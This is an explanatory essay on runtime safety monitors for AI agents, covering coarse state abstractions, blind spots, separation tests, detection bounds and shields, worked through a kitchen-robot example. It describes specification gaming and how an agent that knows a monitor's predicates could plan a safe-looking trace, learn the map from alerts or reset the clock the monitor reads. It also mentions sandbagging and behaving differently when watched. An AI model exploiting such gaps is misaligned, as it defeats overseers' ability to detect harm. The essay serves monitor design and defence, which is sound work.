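# Coarse state abstractions in safety monitors: how harm can pass through states labelled safe, and how to find and close the gaps

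## Monitors, predicates and abstract states

A runtime monitor is a program that watches another system while it runs and raises an alarm, or steps in, when the system breaks a rule. Engineers use monitors when they cannot check every possible behaviour in advance, and AI agents are an extreme case. These are programs, usually built on a large language model, that carry out tasks by taking actions such as calling software tools, changing files or moving a robot. A monitor checks each step as it comes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) surveys monitors of this kind for language-model agents. Some of them pair a trigger with a condition and block an unsafe action before it takes effect.

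Bollig (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* that a monitor can return one of three verdicts at each step: the run certainly satisfies the rule, the run certainly breaks it, or the evidence so far is inconclusive. Verdicts often stay inconclusive because the run is not over and because the monitor typically receives a projection of it, which contains only some of the facts. In one of Bollig's examples, a system emits the same signal at every step, forever. In some runs an error also occurs at one step, but the observer cannot see errors. Faulty and sound runs therefore look identical to the observer, and no monitor can tell them apart.

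A monitor uses a reduced picture of the situation partly to make the computation feasible. The full situation of a robot in a house, for example, has more possible values than any program can tabulate, but a finite summary is manageable. A reduced picture can also make the monitor's evidence more trustworthy. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes an agent that responds to security incidents, and its monitor never receives the raw reports, the credentials or the language model's own notes. Ordinary application code works out the few facts the monitor needs, so the model under supervision does not supply the evidence about itself. A person can also read a short list of facts and dispute it.

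### The kitchen rule

The running example below comes from *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and two colleagues, 2026), which presents a monitor for household robots and self-driving cars. A user tells a household agent, "Prepare dinner while I answer the phone." The agent puts water on to boil. It is then asked to fetch a package from the front porch, and leaves the kitchen. The safety rule is that the agent may stay out of the kitchen for at most 10 minutes while the stove is on.

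A concrete state, written v, is the full situation of the agent and its environment at one moment: where the agent stands, how hot the burner is, what is in the pan, where the towel hangs, whether a child has wandered in. A trajectory is a sequence of concrete states together with the actions that lead from each to the next. A predicate, written φ, is a statement about a concrete state that is either true or false, such as "the stove is on"; φ(v) is 1 if the statement is true of v and 0 if it is false. The designer of the monitor picks some number n of predicates, and the abstraction map turns every concrete state into the list of their truth values:

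s(v) = (φ1(v), φ2(v), …, φn(v))

That list is an abstract state. It represents every concrete state that produces it, and *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calls this set of concrete states a cell. As the agent moves along its trajectory, the map produces a sequence of abstract states, s(v0), s(v1), s(v2) and so on. This sequence is the abstract trace, and it is the monitor's only input.

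Wang and Wei use three predicates for the kitchen: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the time limit has elapsed. These give 2³ = 8 abstract states. Suppose that the clock starts when the agent leaves the kitchen and resets to zero when it returns, which is one of the simplest designs.

| Stove on | Agent in kitchen | 10 minutes elapsed | Situation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Not cooking, agent present | Safe |
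| 0 | 0 | 0 | Not cooking, agent out briefly | Safe |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Not cooking, agent out for long | Safe |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Cannot occur with this clock | Safe |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Cooking, agent present | Safe |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Cooking, agent out briefly | Safe |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Cannot occur with this clock | Safe |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Cooking, agent out for long | **Unsafe** |

An evening with a four-minute trip to the porch produces the trace (0,1,0), (1,1,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0), (0,1,0), which the monitor does not flag. If the agent stops to chat with a neighbour, the trace reaches the unsafe state (1,0,1). ProbGuard tries to act before that point, using recorded runs to estimate how likely each abstract state is to lead to the unsafe one.

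A blind spot is a harmful trajectory whose abstract trace the monitor accepts as safe. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) used the term earlier in a related sense, for agents that learn in simulators. It calls a simulator state a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that map to it. For example, a car that learned to drive in a simulator without ambulances can't tell a real scene with an ambulance from one without, so it drives on when it should pull over. Under this definition, a single bad outcome proves that a state is a blind spot, but good outcomes, however many, leave open the possibility that the action is unacceptable in an unvisited real state that maps to the same simulator state.

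The ambulance case differs in one important way, because there the agent itself lacks the missing fact. A monitor's abstraction limits only the monitor, and the agent may see the towel clearly.

### Four sources of blind spots

An abstraction can miss a hazard because it leaves out a variable. Suppose the agent stands in the kitchen with the stove on and a towel lying across the lit burner. The abstract state is (1,1,0), which is labelled safe. No predicate mentions towels, so evaluating the three predicates more carefully won't reveal the danger. *Home Cooking Fires* (Hall and McGree, National Fire Protection Association, 2023) reports that unattended equipment was a factor in 28 percent of reported US home cooking fires and 48 percent of the deaths in 2017–2021, so the kitchen rule targets the right hazard first. (The association's figures for 2020–2024, given in The Paper's *December is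 a leading month for U.S. home fires* (2025), are a little lower, at 25 and 43 percent.) But heat too close to something combustible accounted for another 10 percent of the fires and 18 percent of the deaths, and the three predicates miss all of these cases unless the cook is also away.

A richer vocabulary can represent the towel. *EMBGuard* (2026), a guardrail for household robots, describes a scene as triples of subject, predicate and object. One example includes a lit burner and a kitchen towel near the counter. Sometimes, though, the designer has no way to measure the missing variable. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts AI-driven robots into 91 dangerous household scenes in a simulator whose objects have no temperature, contents or damage. The study had to drop hygiene as a category because the simulator cannot show dirt. For burns, it checks whether a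 hot pan touches a baby, but it cannot check whether the baby is hurt.

Software monitors leave things out in the same way. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) ran AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor, with a small default rule set that covered destructive file deletion, sending data out by web request, and access to system files. But the paper studied other kinds of failure, such as an agent drifting from its role or rewriting its own goal, which can happen without the agent deleting a file.

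A predicate can merge values that carry different risks. "Stove on" is true for both a low simmer and a full flame under a pan of oil. Hall and McGree say that frying, broiling and boiling need continuous attention, while a cook who is simmering something need only stay in the home and check regularly. If the cook leaves hot oil for nine minutes, the state is (1,0,0) and the monitor raises no alarm. If the cook leaves a barely warm stew for eleven minutes, the state is (1,0,1) and the alarm sounds. The coarse predicate therefore leads to both a missed harm and a false alarm. Raising the time limit would reduce false alarms but miss more harm, and lowering it would do the reverse.

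*An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (2025) points out that any grouping of states causes some loss of this sort; in the extreme case of a single group, the abstraction rules nothing out. A merged value and a missing variable are formally the same defect, since both put a dangerous state and a harmless one in the same cell, but they need different repairs. A stove that already reports its burner setting needs only a second threshold, whereas detecting the towel requires a camera and a way to recognise towels.

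**History lost.** Because the clock returns to zero whenever the agent comes back, an agent can spend nine minutes on the porch and ten seconds in the kitchen, six times over. In 55 minutes of cooking, it attends the stove for one minute. The trace alternates between (1,0,0) and (1,1,0) and never reaches the unsafe state. Every state in it is labelled correctly, but the danger builds up over the whole hour as the pot boils dry, and each reset of the clock erases the record of that build-up.

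A monitor that judges each of a software agent's requests by itself ignores history, so it cannot enforce a rule such as "send no email after opening the payroll folder", which depends on what the agent opened earlier. *VIGIL* (2026) provides a policy language over whole runs because per-request policies cannot state conditions of order and history. Wang and Wei acknowledge that an overly coarse abstraction in their own system, ProbGuard, may omit delayed effects or dependence on the past. ProbGuard's statistical guarantees do not cover the resulting errors.

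**A predicate can be evaluated wrongly** even when the designer has chosen the right one. If the stove is on but its sensor fails and reports "off", the agent can stay out all afternoon and the trace will show (0,0,1), which is read as not cooking and labelled safe. Even a working sensor may measure something slightly different from what the designer had in mind. An electric burner stays hot for some time after it is turned off, so a predicate based on the switch becomes false while the towel can still catch fire.

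It is easy to introduce faults like these without noticing. Chang and colleagues found that three of their simulator's stock predicates did not fit their scenes. "On" required an object's reference point to lie within 10 centimetres of the surface below, so tall objects such as a wine bottle or a bottle of olive oil never counted as standing on the burner. The simulator tested for contact only at the end of each time step, which spans about 25 smaller physics steps, so it could miss a closing door that hit a kitten and knocked it clear in between. Water consisted of 13 small spheres, and a condition such as "water touches the laptop" could refer to only one of them. All three faults biased the results towards recording no harm. After the repairs, the automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 98 of the 100 episodes they watched.

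A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 combined several of these defects. An Uber test car in self-driving mode struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The driving software was not a safety monitor, but it also decided whether to brake using a short description of the scene, in which an object could have a class, a record of past positions and a presumed goal. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classed her as a vehicle, then alternated between vehicle and "other", then classed her as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each change of class discarded her past positions, so the software repeatedly treated her as stationary while she walked towards the car's lane. It gave no goal to objects classed as "other" and no explicit goal to pedestrians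 who were not near a crosswalk, so the right label would have helped mainly by letting a record of her positions build up. The software placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the collision with the braking its design allowed. The abstraction was one cause among several, since the human operator had been looking away from the road and the investigators also faulted Uber's oversight. Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its class changes.

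### Three ways into a blind spot

Nobody in Tempe was trying to evade a monitor. Harm can occur in a monitor's blind spot by accident, because training rewarded the behaviour that leads there, or because the agent knows the abstraction map and plans around it.

Accidental harm is the best documented kind. Chang and colleagues gave twelve AI agents control of a robot arm and collected 1,224 episodes that ended in harm, such as a microwave door closing on a cat. In 48.7 percent of them, the agent never mentioned the victim in its written thoughts, or never described the hazard as a hazard. This figure needs careful interpretation because the agents wrote their thoughts after choosing their actions, and ten of the twelve called more than 87 percent of the same instructions risky when asked about them without having to act. Still, their behavior looks much more like inattention than an attempt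 to fool the judge, since they had no evident reason to think about its predicates.

Suppose a developer trains the kitchen agent by trial and error and deducts points whenever the monitor raises an alarm. Runs in which the agent happens to return to the kitchen every nine minutes lose fewer points, and training reinforces behaviour that scores well. The agent may end up leaving and returning all evening without any representation of time. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a check while defeating its purpose.

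An agent that knows how the monitor maps concrete states to abstract ones doesn't need luck or a long run of rewards to find a gap. It can work out which facts the monitor tracks and choose actions that produce a safe-looking abstract trace. Keeping the map secret is a weak defence, because a monitor may disclose its predicates in normal use. In one of its modes, ProbGuard responds to a predicted violation by adding an alert to the agent's prompt that names the safety rule, the current abstract state and the transition that raised the risk. Wang and Wei do this so that the agent can correct itself, for example by turning off the stove before it leaves, which is sensible for a cooperative agent. But an agent with other aims would learn about the map from the same alert.

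The hard question for anyone judging whether a monitor is adequate is whether agents do plan around their monitors, and what a builder can do about it. Harm caused by accident or training is relevant because it passes through the same gap. A towel fire in testing exposes a gap that a planning agent could also use, and a predicate that closes the gap does so whatever the cause. However, the frequency of accidents does not carry over to the other two cases. A builder may learn that towels land on lit burners once in several thousand evenings and accept that risk, but the estimate holds only while nothing makes the agent more likely to put a towel there, as training or planning can. The abstract trace can't be used to tell whether an accident, training or a plan caused the fire, since it can be identical in all three cases.

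## Checking whether the predicates can tell harm from normal work

A designer can test a set of predicates before building any monitor that uses them. The designer applies the abstraction map to a harmful trajectory and a harmless one, then compares the abstract traces. If the traces are identical, every monitor that reads only the trace, however capable, will treat the two trajectories alike.

### Looking for a matching pair

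The requirement behind this test is the separation condition: no harmful trajectory has the same abstract trace as a harmless one. A monitor that flags every harmful trajectory and no harmless one exists exactly when this condition holds. The proof takes two lines:

- If a harmful and a harmless trajectory share a trace, the monitor receives the same input for both and gives the same output, so it either misses the harm or raises a false alarm.
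- If no such pair exists, a monitor that flags exactly the traces of harmful trajectories makes neither mistake.

A monitor that decides partly by chance does no better, because its probability of raising the alarm is the same for both trajectories.

The proof holds however the monitor reaches its decision. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested this with nine language models as monitors, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. An assistant serves several customers, and one of them asks for a personal detail such as a delivery address. The monitor reads the exchange and must decide whether the assistant gave the customer's own address or leaked someone else's. Xu drew both customers' details from the same small pool and assigned them at random, so the exchange held no clue. All nine models scored at chance, even with transcripts of up to 64 turns. In *Safety Does Not Compose*,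 Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for agents that work through many sessions.

The kitchen predicates fail the test because they give the same values for harmful and normal states. While the agent stands at the stove, a towel on the lit burner and a towel on its hook both give (1,1,0). Hot oil and a barely warm stew, each left for nine minutes, both give (1,0,0).

If "stove on" always means a full flame and the trace has one entry every ten seconds, the agent that keeps leaving for nine minutes and returning for ten seconds produces 54 entries of (1,0,0), one (1,1,0), another 54 entries of (1,0,0), and so on for an hour. No harmless evening produces that trace, so the separation condition can hold, and the original monitor missed the harm only because it judged each state by itself. If the trace records only changes of state, however, six nine-minute trips look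 the same as six harmless one-minute trips, and the condition fails. Showing that the predicates are inadequate therefore requires a harmful run and a harmless run with the same trace, not just a missed harm.

A designer who wants to know whether two traces are identical should compute both and compare them entry by entry, rather than ask a person or a model whether the scenes look alike. In an earlier version of the experiment, Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand and asked two leading language models whether a single exchange could reveal the leak. Both answered no for all 40 scenarios. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be ranked, the leaked value was the larger or later one, so guessing the larger or later value would have beaten chance. Repairing the scenarios overturned three of Xu's findings.

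Predicates can tell some kinds of harm from normal work almost by definition. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a monitor that observes every action of a program and can stop it. If harm means that the program performs some action on a fixed list, the monitor can block all of the harm and nothing else. But the paper points out that some harmful programs perform only ordinary operations, such as writing a file, and the harm lies in what they write. With a predicate such as "the agent wrote a file", the abstract state is the same whether the file contains a stolen customer database or a shopping list.

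The same paper adds a condition that the two-line proof leaves out. A monitor has to be a program, so an exact one exists only if some algorithm can decide which finite traces are forbidden. This condition matters for open-ended software but not for a fixed set of predicates and a limited number of steps, because the possible traces then form a finite list and the monitor could in principle look each one up.

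### Measuring partial overlap

The separation condition usually fails somewhere. How serious the failure is depends on how often harmful and harmless runs share a trace.

Let P0 be the probability distribution of abstract traces over harmless runs, and P1 the distribution over harmful runs. A monitor flags some set of traces. Its detection rate is the probability that P1 gives to that set, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that P0 gives to it. The total variation distance between P0 and P1 is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of traces. It follows at once that

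detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P0, P1).

For traces that can be listed, *Testing Unate Distributions* (2026) gives the usual formula, which adds up the differences trace by trace and halves the total:

TV(P0, P1) = ½ Σ |P0(t) − P1(t)|

Xu states the bound in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless runs that the monitor lets through. Balanced accuracy is at most ½ + ½ TV, which is the same inequality rearranged. The best possible monitor reaches the bound by flagging every trace that is more likely under harm than under normal work.

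Suppose that evenings in the kitchen produce only three abstract traces, with these invented probabilities:

| Trace | Evening | Harmless runs | Harmful runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agent stays in the kitchen | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | One short trip | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| C | Several short trips | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The differences add up to 0.80, so the distance is half that, 0.40. A monitor that flags B and C detects 50 percent of the harm and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of harmless evenings. The difference between these rates is 0.40, so the monitor reaches the bound. It does this even though every trace occurs in both columns, which means the separation condition fails completely.

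A coarser abstraction might merge B and C into "the agent left at least once". The harmless runs then split 0.90 to 0.10 and the harmful ones 0.50 to 0.50. The distance is still 0.40 because B and C are both more common in harmful runs, so the best monitor already treated them alike. If the abstraction instead merges A and B into "at most one trip", the splits are 0.98 to 0.02 and 0.70 to 0.30, and the distance drops to 0.28. A is more common in harmless runs and B in harmful ones, so merging them cancels part of the signal.

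Merging never increases the distance, because |x + y| is never larger than |x| + |y|. This is a special case of the data-processing inequality, which *Testing Unate Distributions* also uses. *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (2012) states the inequality for any function of the data, including random functions. The abstraction map is such a function, so the abstract traces are never easier to tell apart than the full trajectories. An unreliable connection between the agent and its monitor is another such function. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, mention messages from the Mars Science Laboratory that arrive out of order and drones whose telemetry drops out. A designer should run the test on the traces that reach the monitor.

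The distance gives equal weight to the two error rates, which can make a monitor look better than it is. If one evening in a thousand is harmful, the monitor that flags B and C raises 5 correct alarms and 999 false ones over 10,000 evenings. A distance of 0.40 is also compatible with a far more useful monitor that detects 40 percent of the harm and never raises a false alarm. The designer can tell which case applies from the individual traces.

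The bound also depends on how harmful runs are distributed across the traces. If they all move to trace A while harmless runs stay as they were, the distance falls to 0.10. A monitor can reach that figure only by flagging A, which also flags 90 percent of harmless evenings. The existing monitor, which flags B and C, would catch no harmful runs and still raise its false alarms. If harmful runs have the same distribution as harmless ones, the distance is 0 and no monitor beats chance. The predicates are the same in all these cases. So a distance computed from accident records holds for accidents, but training or planning can lower it. If the separation condition holds for everything the agent can do, however, changing the frequencies cannot break it, because no harmful run can produce the same trace as a harmless one.

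A poor test score may mean that the trace lacks the information or that the monitor fails to use it, and the bound helps to show which. Xu built a series of leaks in which the distance was known exactly. Where the distance was 1, the leaked value was always of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of an address, and a 20-line program caught every leak. The nine language models averaged 60.9 percent balanced accuracy, and the best reached 70 percent. Xu then added a sentence to the prompt asking whether the value was of the right kind for the field, and the average for the seven models retested rose from 58.9 to 83.8 percent. The added sentence made no difference where the distance was 0. Newer models may well use more of the information in the trace, but their accuracy still cannot exceed the bound.

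A monitor can also fall short of the bound because it lacks information about what to look for. In a control condition, the leaked value was of the right kind but always came from a particular choice that only the experimenter knew. The distance was again 1, but the models scored 49.8 percent. The bound assumes the monitor is given both distributions, which is rarely true in practice.

The distance is hard to estimate from recorded runs. The kitchen has six abstract states that can occur, so 30 readings allow up to 6³⁰ different traces, about 2 × 10²³. In a log of a few thousand evenings, hardly any trace will appear twice, so the formula will return a value near 1 whatever the true distance is. A designer can get a reliable lower limit by testing a monitor on fresh runs, because its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate can exceed the true distance only through sampling error. An upper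 limit requires a model of how the traces arise, or a matching pair for each important hazard.

### Faults that become known late or never

The separation condition compares complete runs, but a monitor has to act during the run. Bollig treats the timing with two notions from the theory of fault detection. A system is diagnosable if the observer eventually knows about every fault that occurs, and opaque if the observer never knows. The observer knows about a fault when every possible run of the system that fits the observations so far contains it.

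Bollig's notes illustrate this with four small systems. Each can run normally forever, emitting the signal p at every step. Each can also have an error that the observer cannot see directly, and the systems differ in what happens after the error.

| System | Faulty run | When the observer knows |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Error occurs alongside p, then p once more, then signal r forever | Two steps after the error |
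| S2 | Error occurs alongside p, then p forever | Never |
| S3 | Error occurs in place of p, then p forever | Immediately, from the missing p |
| S4 | Error occurs alongside p, then p for any finite time, then r forever | Eventually, with no limit on the delay |

In the kitchen, the error might be a towel falling on the lit burner, and r might be a smoke alarm. In S1, the alarm always sounds two readings later. S2, the example from the previous section, has no alarm and is both opaque and undiagnosable. In S3, the towel briefly blocks a sensor, and the resulting gap in the readings reveals the error. In S4, the towel may smoulder for any length of time before the alarm sounds.

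S4 counts as diagnosable, but the alarm may sound too late to help put out the fire, because for any deadline, some faulty run stays undetected beyond it. The result also assumes that the alarm must eventually sound. If the designer admits even one run in which the towel smoulders forever without setting off the alarm, that run looks exactly like normal operation, and the system is no longer diagnosable. Bollig observes that in a finite model where every path counts as a possible run, eventual detection always comes with a fixed deadline. S4 can be diagnosable without a fixed deadline only because its definition excludes endless smouldering.

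A safety monitor therefore needs the bounded version, in which the observer must detect every fault within D steps, and D must be short enough to leave time to act. Bollig proves that this fails exactly when two runs exist such that one has a fault at some step k, the other has no fault up to step k + D, and both give the same observations up to step k + D. This adds a deadline to the separation condition. If no such pair exists, a monitor can flag every fault within D steps without flagging any fault-free run.

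For a finite model, a program can search for the pair by running two copies of the model in step and allowing only moves that look the same to the observer. It checks whether one copy can have an error while the other stays clean for D more steps. This search takes polynomial time. By contrast, Bollig shows that deciding whether a system is opaque is PSPACE-complete, so researchers generally expect it to need exponential time in the worst case.

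Many real systems are probably neither diagnosable nor opaque. For example, a smoke alarm might detect some burner fires but miss others under the extractor fan, so the observer learns of only some faults. A builder who finds one detected fire in the logs can rule out opacity, but needs much more evidence to establish diagnosability.

Even with a short deadline, a diagnosis comes after the fault has happened. If the designer defines the fault as "the kitchen is on fire", a perfect diagnosis arrives too late. The fault in the test should be an earlier condition, such as a towel touching a lit burner, that still leaves time to prevent the damage.

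Bollig also proves that a single observer can detect every fault within D steps if and only if it can confirm, at any point after the first D steps of a fault-free run, that nothing had gone wrong up to D steps earlier.

### True, false and unknown

Bollig's monitor returns true if every run of the model that fits the observations so far satisfies the rule, false if every such run breaks it, and unknown otherwise. The true and false verdicts are final, because further observations can only shrink the set of possible runs.

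In system S1, the verdict on the rule "no error ever occurs" is unknown while the observer receives only p, and becomes false when r arrives. It never becomes true, since an error could always come later. In S2, the verdict stays unknown forever. Bollig's notes call a sequence of observations "ugly" if no continuation leads to a definite verdict.

A monitor for an agent must eventually allow the action or stop it, so someone has to decide what happens when the verdict is unknown. That decision is implicit in the previous section's table for the kitchen rule, which labels (1,1,0), cooking with the agent present, as safe. The label is correct for the rule about leaving the stove. For a rule about towels on burners, the verdict in (1,1,0) is unknown. Treating it as safe creates the blind spot, while treating it as unsafe would forbid cooking altogether. The designer can accept the risk or add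 a predicate, but should at least record that the monitor has no evidence either way.

Language models do not reliably return "unknown" when they should. Xu gave the monitors the option to answer that they could not verify a case, and tested them on examples where the exchange provably did not contain the answer. They chose that option 12.6 percent of the time on average, and no model chose it more than 24 percent of the time. The small Llama model approved 98 percent of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81 percent of the harmless exchanges. It is safer to work out in advance which traces are ambiguous and have ordinary code return "unknown" for them.

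When the predicates cannot tell harm from normal work, a probabilistic model can sometimes give the probability of harm. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) describes a car whose sensor recognises a dry road but cannot tell whether the car is on an icy road or has left the road. After a dry reading and then an icy one, the probability that the car is off the road is 1 in 10. After a second icy reading, it is 13 in 22. If the alarm threshold is 1 in 4, a simple monitor can sound the alarm after two icy readings in a row. Van der Maas and Junges call a monitor correct if it raises the alarm on every sequence of readings whose risk is above the threshold and on none whose risk is below it. This monitor is correct by that definition, although the car is still on the road in 9 out of 22 cases after the readings dry, icy, icy.

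In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) make the same point with the example of a plane approaching a runway that has vehicles on it. The risk of a collision depends on the vehicles' actual positions, but the monitor receives only where they appear to be, so even the ideal monitor for those observations can misjudge the danger. If a monitor's documentation calls it "correct", that may therefore mean only that it makes the best use of its trace, even when the trace has too little information to judge the danger reliably.

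### What the test needs

The separation test needs a description of harm in terms of concrete states, and a model of what the agent and its environment can do.

The description of harm has to use facts that the predicates might lack, such as what is touching the burner. This step is easy to skip without noticing. Wang and colleagues, who built ProbGuard, assume that domain experts define what is unsafe in terms of the abstract states. Under that assumption, harm in the kitchen is the state (1,0,1), and the separation condition holds automatically because a trace either contains that state or doesn't. The towel fire no longer counts as a failure, because nobody has described it as harm. The assumption is reasonable for a monitor that predicts violations of a given rule, but it cannot support a claim that the rule covers the danger.

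Without such a description, a designer can check whether the monitor enforces its own rule, but not whether the predicates are adequate. An incomplete description still helps. If the designer lists towel fires and finds a matching pair, the predicates have a real gap. If no listed hazard produces a pair, the predicates are adequate for those hazards, within the model, but they may still miss a hazard nobody listed, such as a gas leak.

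Some harms can't be identified from a single trajectory. Whether an agent underperforms on purpose, or behaves differently when it believes someone is watching, depends on how it would have behaved in other circumstances. Xu includes the leak between customers here too, because the test for it is whether the answer changes when another customer's data changes. To detect these harms, the monitor needs a second run to compare with the first. Xu's models averaged 90.0 percent balanced accuracy when they received a real second run and an explicit rule for the comparison, but 50.4 percent when they had to reason about a hypothetical second run.

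If there is no model of the agent, recorded runs can be used instead, but they can only show that the predicates fail to tell harm from normal work, not that they succeed. Two logged runs with the same abstract trace, one harmful and one harmless, prove the failure because both really happened. Finding no such pair shows little, because the log may lack the relevant behaviour or the relevant facts. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) raises the question of whether AgentDojo and STAC, two benchmarks of attacks on agents, record the relevant facts. STAC builds its attacks from chains of calls that are each harmless alone, and their reported success rate is above 90 percent. A rule against such chains can only be tested on records that preserve the links between the calls. Replaying old records also holds the agent's behaviour fixed, so the result does not cover an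 agent that adapts to the monitor.

Alternatively, the model can include every action that the agent could conceivably take. If the separation condition holds for this model, it also holds for the real agent, because the model covers everything the agent can do. A failure is less conclusive, because one of the two matching runs may be impossible in practice. Bollig warns that models which leave details open can include executions that the real system would never produce. Before splitting an abstract state to separate the pair, the designer should try to reproduce both runs in a simulator or, with a fire extinguisher at hand, in the real kitchen.

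## Choosing between worst-case and learned monitors

A model that includes every action the agent could conceivably take is an over-approximation, because it allows every behaviour the real system can show and usually some that it can't. Some builders start from such a model and have the monitor block any action that could lead to harm in that model. Others record how the agent usually behaves and have the monitor step in when it estimates from those records that harm is likely. The two designs may perform equally well in ordinary use, but their performance differs when the agent's behaviour changes, whether through further training, a new prompt, a newer language model or a deliberate plan to get around the monitor. The builder therefore needs to know whether the monitor's guarantee still holds after such a change.

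### How a shield works

A shield is a monitor that blocks any action that could lead to an unsafe abstract state. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built shields for agents that learn by trial and error, which might otherwise cause accidents while they learn. One of their examples is a controller for a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and loses up to 1 litre per second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second. The controller can open or close the valve, but must then leave it alone for at least three seconds to limit wear. The tank must never overflow or run dry. Building the shield takes four steps:

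1. The designer writes a specification of what must never happen, in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. A program turns it into an automaton, a simple machine that follows the run and enters an error state as soon as the run breaks a rule.
2. The designer describes how the tank can behave, using only facts that matter for safety. The level can rise by at most 2 litres in a second, for example, while the heater's energy use plays no part. This abstract model may be coarse, but it must allow every run that the real tank can produce.
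3. A program combines the specification and the model into a safety game with two players. In each round, the environment picks any observation that the model allows, and the controller then picks an action. The controller loses if the run ever breaks the specification. The program works out the winning region, which consists of the states from which the controller can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. The tank's game has 602 states.
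4. In each state, the shield allows exactly those actions that keep the game in the winning region, whatever the environment does next.

The finished shield does not let the controller open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This limit, which the specification does not state, follows from the game because an open valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres may flow in and none out. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this with a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake before it reaches the edge. A monitor that checked only for an overflow would raise the alarm too late to prevent one.

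A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before each choice, or it can check the action the agent chooses and replace it if it is unsafe. A shield that replaces actions has to stay in place after training, since the agent may never learn to avoid the actions the shield kept replacing.

### The rule for cells

Many systems have quantities that vary continuously, such as speed or temperature. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *UPPAAL COSHY*, present a tool that divides the possible values into a grid of rectangular cells and builds a shield for the grid. A cell counts as safe if it meets two conditions:

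- every state in it satisfies the safety rule;
- at least one action leads from it only to safe cells.

The definition refers to itself, so the tool applies it by elimination. It starts with all the cells that meet the first condition, then repeatedly deletes every cell that has no action leading only to remaining cells. This ends when no more cells can be deleted, which must happen because the number of cells is finite. The shield then allows an action in a cell only if every cell the action can lead to is among those that remain.

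An action "leads" from one cell to another if it can take at least one state in the first cell to a state in the second. One dangerous state therefore makes its whole cell count as dangerous, so the grid is an over-approximation.

The same rule works for predicates, since an abstract state is also a cell. Suppose that the kitchen agent, once it is out, can either stay out for another minute or walk back, which takes up to two minutes. The state (1,0,0), cooking with the agent out briefly, meets the first condition. But it includes the moment when nine and a half minutes have passed, and from there both choices can break the ten-minute limit, so the rule deletes the state. Leaving the kitchen with the stove on would lead to that state, so the shield blocks that too, and the agent can't fetch the package while it is cooking.

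Two extra predicates, "7 minutes elapsed" and "8 minutes elapsed", divide the state into three and give a more useful shield:

| Time out with stove on | Stay out one more minute | Walk back (up to 2 minutes) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 minutes | Still under 8 minutes | Back before 9 minutes | Both allowed |
| 7 to under 8 minutes | Reaches 8 minutes or more | Back before 10 minutes | Only walking back allowed |
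| 8 to under 10 minutes | May reach 10 minutes | May reach 10 minutes | Not a safe cell |

The agent can now make its four-minute trip, and the shield makes it turn back before eight minutes have passed.

### Why the guarantee holds for every policy

Brorholt and colleagues' central theorem is that if a shield is correct for the cells, it is also correct for the real states inside them. An agent that starts in a safe cell has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads only to safe cells, wherever in the cell the agent is. The same is true at every later step, so the agent stays in safe cells. This holds for any policy, meaning any way of choosing among the allowed actions, whether it comes from training, a prompt or a plan.

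Knowing the map therefore doesn't help an agent break the rule. It can work out that the shield will make it turn back at the eight-minute mark and spend every evening on the porch until then, but each trip still ends in time. But it would operate much closer to the limit than an ordinary agent. If the model allows two minutes for a walk back that sometimes takes three, an agent that always waits until the last moment will run into the error, though one on a four-minute errand probably never will.

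Brorholt and colleagues tested a case where the training objective favours the harm. An agent has to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it, but each hit adds a penalty. Trained only to minimise the penalty, the agent learned never to hit the ball, which came to rest in all 10,000 simulated runs. With the same objective and a shield, the agent hit the ball about 35 times in two minutes, and the ball never came to rest in 10,000 runs.

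Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then produce a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards. If a shield blocks too much, the builder needs a more precise model.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem assumes that the model contains every real transition, and leaving out a variable can break that assumption without warning. The user of UPPAAL COSHY lists the variables that the grid should cover, and the tool fixes all the others at their initial values. Brorholt and colleagues warn that this can make the shield unsound. Their rule of thumb is to leave out a variable only if it always has the same value when the agent acts, or if it only tracks performance, such as cost. In the kitchen, the builder might leave out the lock on the front door. The door is then always unlocked in the model, and the assumption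 that the agent can walk back in two minutes fails if the door locks behind it. The model can also leave out actions. If it has no action for resetting the clock that the monitor reads, the proof doesn't cover an agent that resets it.

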